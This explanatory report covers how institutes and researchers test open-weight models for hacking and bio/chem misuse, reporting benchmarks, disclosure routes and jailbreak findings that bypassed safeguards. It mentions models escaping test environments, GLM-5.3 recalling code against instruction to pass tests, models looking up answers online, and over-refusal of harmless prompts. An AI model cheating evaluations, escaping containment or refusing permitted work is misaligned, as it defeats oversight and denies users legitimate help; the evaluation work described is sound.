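Mindgard did not show that Kimi's advice would work, as the Indian newspaper Mint also noted. Instructions for a biological weapon can be fluent but wrong, and checking them requires expertise that few security firms have. The finding is good evidence that the safeguards failed but weak evidence that the models would help anyone build a weapon. Mindgard also sells AI security testing, so it benefits from attention to such failures.

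The news accounts do not mention Mindgard or Moonshot informing any government institute. AISI and CAISI were already testing Kimi K3 in July, but their published preliminary assessment was about hacking. A private report on biological weapons could have given them a reason to examine that danger too.

The timing also limited what Moonshot could do. According to CAISI, Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Those eleven days were the last chance to correct K3 in every copy, and Mindgard first wrote on 27 July. The possible route to the internet is easier to close, because whoever runs the connected computers can do so without changing the model.

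### Qualified alerts in the European Union

European law offers a more formal route to a regulator, but independent researchers can't use it directly. They also fall outside the reporting tools that the AI Office introduced in August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three of them. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. The third tool accepts complaints from companies that have built a product on someone else's model, so a business that built on an open-weight model could complain about the model's developer, but a university group that only tested the model could not.

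The 60-member scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a problem. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) gives two possible grounds: the model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it may meet the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground can apply to a model trained with less computation than the usual threshold if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can consider the model's size, training data and number of users.

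The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows any member of the panel to start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. A majority of all members must then approve it, which means at least 31 votes if the panel is full. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the relevant facts and the reasons for the suspicion.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. It can demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start when that evidence arrives.

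An outside researcher therefore has to persuade at least one member to take up the finding, and that member has to persuade 30 more. The first step may not be very hard. According to the European Commission, most members work in universities, and the panel includes Gleave and Yoshua Bengio. The panel can also hold a hearing to gather evidence if at least three members ask for one. But it must publish who took part and what it concluded, so a hearing is a poor place to describe a dangerous flaw for the first time.

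The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert. Its latest account of the panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), does not mention one. The panel could have sent an alert confidentially, since the rules do not expressly require it to publish alerts. Its known contribution to enforcement so far is suggesting questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. At the November meeting, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

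The AI Office can also act without an alert. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. An alert would require the Office to respond to a particular concern within two weeks.

### Legal risks for researchers

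Testing a closed model for dangerous answers usually violates the developer's usage policy. The developer's terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which researchers often need for systematic tests. Some companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, which the companies often exclude from their security programmes.

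Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a broader "safe harbour". A company would publish rules for testing and commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken them. Their paper includes legal wording that companies can adopt.

Open weights remove some of the risk for researchers, who can run a private copy without using the developer's service. They then have no account to lose and no terms of service to break, though the model's licence may set its own conditions. But a developer's promise cannot protect them from criminal law. Someone who tests whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could commit an offence if it does. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a better reporting system does not resolve these questions of liability.

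### Whether publishing flaws helps attackers

The main objection to publication is that criminals can read the findings too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, because people could use it in the meantime to extract dangerous information. Flaws also often carry over between models, so a method that researchers publish for an open-weight model might work on a more capable closed one, whose developer has had no warning. Even private reporting has a risk, since a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for thieves.

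The reply is that attackers do not depend on researchers' publications. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. Research by one of the two authors combined simple techniques that were already public and found, in two of four leading models, tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. If researchers stay silent, attackers may still know how weak the safeguards are while policymakers and users do not.

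Companies can also ignore a private report, and they have a reason to, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. The prospect of publication gives them an incentive to answer, but Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard's emails or blog post until a journalist called.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe the flaw in general terms once the developer had fixed it or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. The time limit is essential for open-weight models, because a rule that made researchers wait for a complete fix could prevent them from ever publishing. Mindgard did roughly what the compromise would allow when it waited nearly seven weeks and left out the essential details.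 But readers cannot check a finding described only in general terms, so an institute that wanted to rely on it would need to see the full version privately or repeat the work itself.

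## Measuring hacking ability with academic benchmarks and simulated networks

An institute can check outside work most easily when researchers publish the whole test. Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench came out in May 2026 with its tasks, grading software and records of how the publicly available models behaved. Less than two months later, CAISI was using it to assess a Chinese open-weight model.

### ExploitBench and CTF-Archive

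An exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw. Many earlier benchmarks counted an exploit as successful if it crashed the program. But attackers usually want control of the computer, and getting from a crash to control is the hard part. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore splits the work into 16 achievements, called flags, and records which ones each model reached.

The flags mark increasingly advanced levels of attack. At the lowest level, the model gets the program to run the flawed code. It must then trigger the flaw, so that the program misbehaves where a repaired copy would not. The next flags require the model to read and change memory inside the program's "sandbox", a barrier meant to contain attacks, and then outside it. At the highest level, the model takes over the program and runs code of its own choosing, which is known as arbitrary code execution.

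All 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is an unusually hard target. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on any one of these flaws. Lee and Brumley left V8's normal defences on.

The model also gets a lot of help. It has V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, and up to 300 turns, each made up of some reasoning and one action. A high score therefore shows that a model could help attack people who have not yet installed a fix, not that it can find unknown flaws. There are usually many such people in the days after a patch appears.

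A program scores the model's work without using an AI judge or relying on the model's claims about what it did. To test whether a model can read protected memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the model can report it. It repeats the test with new numbers, so a guessed or copied answer fails.

In the original tests, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview regularly reached arbitrary code execution, doing so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic had not released that model to the public and gave the researchers access under a collaboration agreement. The Chinese models GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 nearly always reached the flaw in the code but rarely did more than trigger it. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties.

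CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run on its own testing software and changed how it reports the results. Lee and Brumley count the flaws on which a model reached each rung in the best of three runs, while CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags that the model captured. CAISI also switched on automatic nudges, such as a reminder to submit unfinished work for marking. Lee and Brumley had left these out of their main results because the nudges affected models so differently. With nudges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. CAISI's scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with those in the original paper.

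CAISI's other main hacking test in 2026, CTF-Archive, also draws on university work. CAISI built this public benchmark from 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. In each challenge, the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

These tests replaced the public benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench, which CAISI used to measure hacking in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 already solved 73.5 per cent of Cybench, which left limited room to tell stronger models apart. Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, solved 40 per cent. CAISI needs a steady supply of harder tests and can't build them all itself. It also makes private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

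### Inspect, the shared testing software

A model can't attack anything by itself. Other software has to give it the task, run the commands it generates, return the output to it and determine when to stop. Evaluators call this software a scaffold, and a better one can raise a model's score considerably. If two teams test two models with different scaffolds, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

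AISI's answer to this problem is Inspect, a free framework that handles all these jobs and the scoring. AISI released the code in April 2024, according to AISI's *Blog*, and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. A university group can write a benchmark for Inspect, and an institute can then run it without building a new scaffold. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent for its 2026 tests. The agent works in a loop in which the model reasons about the problem, takes an action, reads the result and starts again. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the loop to match the Carnegie Mellon version closely.

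Evaluators using the same code can still choose different instructions, settings and numbers of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of these choices. An error in a shared framework could also affect everyone's results in the same way, although more people look for errors when the code is public.

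### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai, so the company could not see the questions or adjust the model during the tests. The results apply to a copy that a private user might run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

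When a tester runs a private copy, a wrong setting can make a good model look weak. CAISI also used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. To check the setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one from a mathematics competition, and got the same results. This is good evidence that the model worked properly on short questions, but weaker evidence that it did so on long hacking tasks, where more can go wrong. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for comparison.

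CAISI's hacking results, as percentages, were:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI tested the closed models in this comparison without their usual filters, to measure the most they could do. An ordinary customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would get less help with hacking than these scores suggest, while someone running a private copy of GLM-5.2 would face no such filters. The difference in what a criminal could use is therefore smaller than the difference in ability.

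CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with ten years' experience. AISI wrote these tasks itself, so flaws in ExploitBench or CTF-Archive would not explain the two institutes' agreement.

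CAISI then tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help, and the result depended heavily on how it asked. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, the model never refused and kept working on the attacks.

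This is probably because an ExploitBench task looks like ordinary security work. Companies pay people to build exploits to show how serious a flaw is, and nothing in the task suggests a crime. An attacker can leave out their purpose. If CAISI had used only the openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 would have looked much safer than it was. CAISI describes even the worse result as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, since users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards on biology than American models.

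AISI had little trouble with refusals either. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mainly when it involved taking a program apart to see how it worked. AISI repeated the request a few times, and the model did the task.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

To compare models that have not all taken the same tests, the institutes use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners can use it to compare pupils who sat different exams, as long as enough questions overlap.

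The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. In the version that CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two. A computer finds the scores that best fit the record of successes and failures. On CAISI's charts, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

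The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1 and the model succeeds half the time. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, so it succeeds ten times in 11, or about 91 per cent of the time. The same 400 points raises a success rate of 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, and a rate of 91 per cent to about 99 per cent. The same gap in ability can therefore change the success rate by a lot or a little, depending on how hard the task is.

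CAISI fitted its general scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and made a separate scale for hacking. The method can also estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from partial results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and estimated that the model would have scored 32 per cent on the full set.

A single scale has the weakness of treating hacking as one skill. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 was 22 points ahead on CTF-Archive. The combined ability scores don't show this difference. The separate results may be more useful to a company that wants to know whether a model threatens its web browser or its office network.

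### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on about 20. A pass-or-fail benchmark would have given it zero, but the ladder showed that it could do much of the earlier work, and a skilled person might be able to finish the rest.

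The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires finding weaknesses, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and reverse-engineering programs. The attack has 32 steps in nine stages, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

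Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average over ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the best American models had averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt. Four closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 per cent to 45 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 2.5 per cent, and if it were at the top, the chance of one or fewer would be about the same. An attacker who can try ten times could therefore have anywhere from about a 2.5 per cent to an almost 100 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

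A score of zero has the same problem, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. An earlier open-weight model may therefore have been able to complete the attack but failed every attempt by chance, so Kimi K3's single success does not show when open-weight models first gained this ability. The difference between one success and seven is less likely to be due to chance. Two equally good models would produce so large a gap only about 2 per cent of the time.

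The average number of steps is more informative, because every attempt contributes to it even if the model never finishes. By this measure, Kimi K3 is clearly between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, and ExploitBench gives the same order. But the average doesn't show why a model got stuck. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The cause matters because someone could help the model past a single hard step more easily than they could manage the whole attack for it.

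CAISI also gives Kimi K3 an overall hacking score on the common scale. This score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench, while most of the other models had also done other kinds of tasks. The score therefore mainly measures how well Kimi K3 develops exploits.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one, and neither institute has explained the difference. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. CAISI gives a margin of 0.9 points on its figure, which appears to be a standard error. If the joint figure is about as precise, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 50 times.

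The institutes may have used different settings or a different number of runs. Lee and Brumley's results with nudges show that such choices can change a score by more than this difference. Z.ai later gave 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 in its own comparison, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The Decoder reports the same figure from the institutes' chart. Z.ai may have repeated the test or copied the institutes' figure.

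The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, because Kimi K3 was eight points ahead of GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. But it means a difference of two or three points between scores from separate reports should carry little weight, even when the same institute produced both reports.

### After the weights came out

The two institutes updated their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 12 August, after Moonshot released the weights, but still called it preliminary. AISI's list of publications included no fuller assessment by late November. The official view therefore still rests on a small set of tests of the version Moonshot hosted.

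One later result fits that view. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic tested whether models could take full control of a program. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while Mythos succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts.

By then the institutes had a stronger open-weight model to examine. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August and released the weights later. The company reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) noted that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models.

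CAISI used four benchmarks for that assessment, and some of the scores were much lower than Z.ai's ExploitBench figure. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4 per cent of the tasks in SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4 per cent in ExploitGym and 7.7 per cent in OSS-Fuzz, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*. ExploitGym has 898 tasks and gives no credit for partial progress. The low ExploitGym score does not contradict the higher ExploitBench score, because the two benchmarks count different things.

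Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench 410 times, and it built a complete working attack in 50 runs (12 per cent). Mythos did so in 56 (14 per cent), so the two models look almost equal on this measure.

Those percentages also show how much the counting rule matters. Lee and Brumley counted an attack as complete if it succeeded in at least one of three runs, which gave Mythos Preview 18 of 41 flaws, or 44 per cent. Their method is suited to testing whether a model can ever do something, while Anthropic's shows how reliably it does it. The rule does not explain the whole difference, because Lee and Brumley's figures imply that Mythos Preview succeeded in at least a fifth of its individual runs. Anthropic's test must therefore have differed in other ways too.

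### Memorised answers and cheating

Scale kept its DualChem questions private to prevent contamination, which occurs when models learn a test's answers in training. ExploitBench is public, and its random numbers prevent a model from submitting a memorized answer, but the model could still remember a published attack on the same flaw.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found strong signs of this kind of problem in GLM-5.3. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model reconstructed code from memory in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes confirmed a flaw it had already found.

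The model broke no rule in that test. Irregular then told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did, and used the code to reach correct answers. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented this, because the knowledge was in the model's weights.

Memorised code is probably less useful in a real attack. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, but a flaw that was always in the program is also in the memorised code, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a reason to distrust tests that plant flaws in well-known software. It doesn't show that the model's other successes were false, and Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

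Models with internet access can also look up the answers. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task with a solution it had found online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none among the other models it checked, which included two of DeepSeek's. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating of some kind in all its hacking evaluations. Evaluators can't detect cheating from a score alone, so they have to read the record of what the model did. AISI has published a tool called Inspect Scout to help with that.

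Institutes can also keep some tests private. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested this ability with PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, and found GLM-5.2 well below even the older Opus 4.6. Inflated public scores could explain the gap, though GLM-5.2 may just be worse at this kind of work.

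Testing models on new targets also avoids the problem. The Israeli security company A Security generated web applications with planted flaws especially for its test, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, found 86 per cent per run, level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and ahead of the other closed models.

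Memorisation can't explain those results, but they don't show that open-weight models have caught up in general. The comparison included no Anthropic models. All the models worked inside A Security's four-agent hacking system, which gave them the same leads and may have reduced the differences between them. The company sells AI security products, so it benefits from showing that its system works well with cheap models.

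### Missing defenders

"The Last Ones" has no defenders or security software to stop an intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a route to the database exists, which an attacker on a real network could not assume.

AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. Such networks exist, and a criminal can choose which ones to attack. But the test can't show how often a model would get through a well-run company's defences. A real attacker also may not be able to repeat a failed attempt ten times, because the first one may alert the victim.

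A Security included some defences, such as firewalls and limits on how quickly a visitor can send requests. These can slow an attack on a website, but they don't replace a team that investigates alarms and disconnects infected machines. Irregular based its 13 attack scenarios on real incidents and required the model to recover from failed approaches. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, whose tests were not identical, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

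### How hard the evaluators try

Simulated networks without defenders make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, while limited elicitation makes it look less dangerous. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and that its results probably underestimate their abilities slightly.

Small changes to how a model is tested can measurably affect its score. In CAISI's assessment, a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out an answer raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent. More time also helps, as Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 solved 29 ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour limit and 39 with a six-hour limit. AISI and Irregular have likewise found that evaluators need to allow many tokens to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks.

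An attacker can spend more than an evaluator if the target is valuable enough, and open-weight models make each attempt cheaper. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was much less capable.

Further training can change a model far more than a better prompt can. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the newer model, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. The company had not expected hacking ability to grow so quickly. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's effort, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can continue training a model whose weights are public. CAISI's July score was for GLM-5.2 as released, and much of the ability that appeared two months later came from further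 training of the same base model.

The benchmarks also don't measure what a model can do when working with a skilled person. IlSoftware.it, citing Anthropic's account, reported that during a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a simulated victim's computer. ExploitBench could not have revealed this ability, because in that test the model is given the flaw's location and works alone.

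## Biology and chemistry: question sets, refusal tests and trials with novices

Research on biological and chemical misuse relies on indirect tests, because evaluators cannot safely ask a model to help make a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works. In cybersecurity, by contrast, they can let a model attack a simulated company network and count the steps it completes. The indirect tests separately measure whether a model can answer technical questions correctly, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether people achieve more with the model than without it. Separate tests are needed because a model might refuse questions it could answer correctly, or answer freely but incorrectly.

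### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the most widely used tests of hazardous biological knowledge. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and has 322 questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The questions are about troubleshooting failed experiments, and virologists learn much of this in the laboratory rather than from textbooks.

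Marking is strict in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one to get it right. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22 per cent. In 2025 the best model outscored 94 per cent of them, even on questions from their own specialities. The latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent, about the same as teams of top virologists.

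That range does not show how open-weight models perform, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a rough indication. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for GPT-5.5. On science olympiad problems it scored 74.5 per cent, about five points below both. Chance could account for gaps of this size, so the best open-weight models probably answer general science questions about as well as the closed models on public sale. But a model whose developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data could do well on GPQA and still do poorly on questions about handling viruses.

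The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own questions for the tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It used two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than these experts, and almost 90 per cent higher on the troubleshooting questions. AI models mark the answers, and AISI acknowledges that it is still working on how to check their marking.

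Official statements about biology therefore rest on more than SecureBio's test. Two organisations wrote separate sets of written troubleshooting questions, and both found that models now answer them better than specialists do. In chemistry, Scale's DualChem benchmark adds another private set of questions.

A high score still does not necessarily mean success in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Some tasks also require manual skill or a trained eye, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy. Errors also accumulate over a project. If good advice gave someone a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right the first time,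 they would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time.

### Whether models will answer

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures refusals using 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide the prompts into three tiers of risk. They want models to refuse almost everyone who enters the 249 prompts in the top tier, which cover a narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 prompts concern research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. Models should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are close to dangerous subjects. Without these, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

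Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, using AISI's Inspect software. They used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for, and all three agreed in about 96 per cent of cases.

The share of the 398 risky prompts that models refused varied enormously:

| Model | Weights | Risky prompts refused (%) |
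|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Closed | 67.2 |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 47.1 |
| GPT-oss 20B | Open | 37.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6 |

The GPT-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight releases. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both refused less than 30 per cent. Closed models are not always stricter, since several older ones also refused less than 30 per cent. Strict models can also refuse harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of these, while most models answered more than 98 per cent.

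One permissive model is enough to undo much of the benefit of the strict ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts in at least four of ten attempts per prompt. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, and BioTIER does not test whether answers are correct.

SecureBio also found that a model's refusals can change after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July 2026, weeks after the original runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts had risen from 45.5 per cent to 73.5 per cent. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on risky prompts fell from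 88.5 per cent to about 80 per cent within a month, though most models stayed steady.

These changes seem to come mainly from the companies' services rather than the models. In the first test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model produced all the refusals. In the second, a filter on Google's service produced nearly all of them. A downloaded model has no such filter for its developer to adjust, so its refusals should stay the same apart from random variation between answers. An institute can therefore rely on an open-weight model's refusal score for longer, provided nobody has modified the copy.

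CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 also concerned refusals. CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive questions and measured how often each model fully answered them and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, which matches what the public could use.

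The same models rank in the same order on BioTIER. GLM-5.2 refused more than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but much less than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Since SecureBio and CAISI wrote their questions separately, this ranking probably does not depend on either group's choice of questions.

Neither organisation checked the answers for accuracy. CAISI's test would count a long, confident and wrong answer as a worse failure of safeguards than a short correct hint, even though the wrong answer might delay a would-be weapon-maker by months. CAISI's assessment therefore does not show whether GLM-5.2's advice would work or whether a novice could follow it. For an open-weight model, these questions matter more than whether it refuses, because a user who removes the refusals still cannot easily tell which answers are wrong.

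### Why the questions stay secret

Biology and chemistry evaluators publish much less than Lee and Brumley did with ExploitBench. CAISI and AISI keep their hazardous questions private, and AISI's charts identify some tasks only by a letter and a field, such as "Task B (Virology)". SecureBio shares BioTIER's prompts on request with people who have a legitimate reason to evaluate models.

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but evaluators in this field also worry that publishing them would inform attackers. A list of the questions experts consider most dangerous would show a weapon-maker what to learn. The results can be sensitive too. Marshall and colleagues found one high-risk subject on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt, and they withheld its name to avoid telling people where to look.

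As with DualChem, outsiders cannot check the questions or the marking. CAISI published its biology results only as charts, without sample questions. SecureBio has done more to make up for this by putting every prompt through three rounds of expert review and publishing a detailed account of its marking. Several AI companies helped fund the development of BioTIER, and Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis. An institute that wanted to rely on BioTIER could ask for the prompts and run them itself, but a university reader without a record in the field probably could not.

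### Uplift on paper and on screen

Researchers test whether a model helps people by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the internet. In an early example, RAND's 2024 exercise, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a model as well. Expert judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. NTIA cited the exercise in its report on open weights, but it is now mainly of historical interest because only 36 people took part, the models dated from 2023, and refusals hindered the participants.

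Later studies of written work found large effects. The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the lower end would be a substantial effect. However, the institute did not publish the number of participants or how it assigned them to groups, so other researchers can't check for bias.

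Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. People with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly of those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

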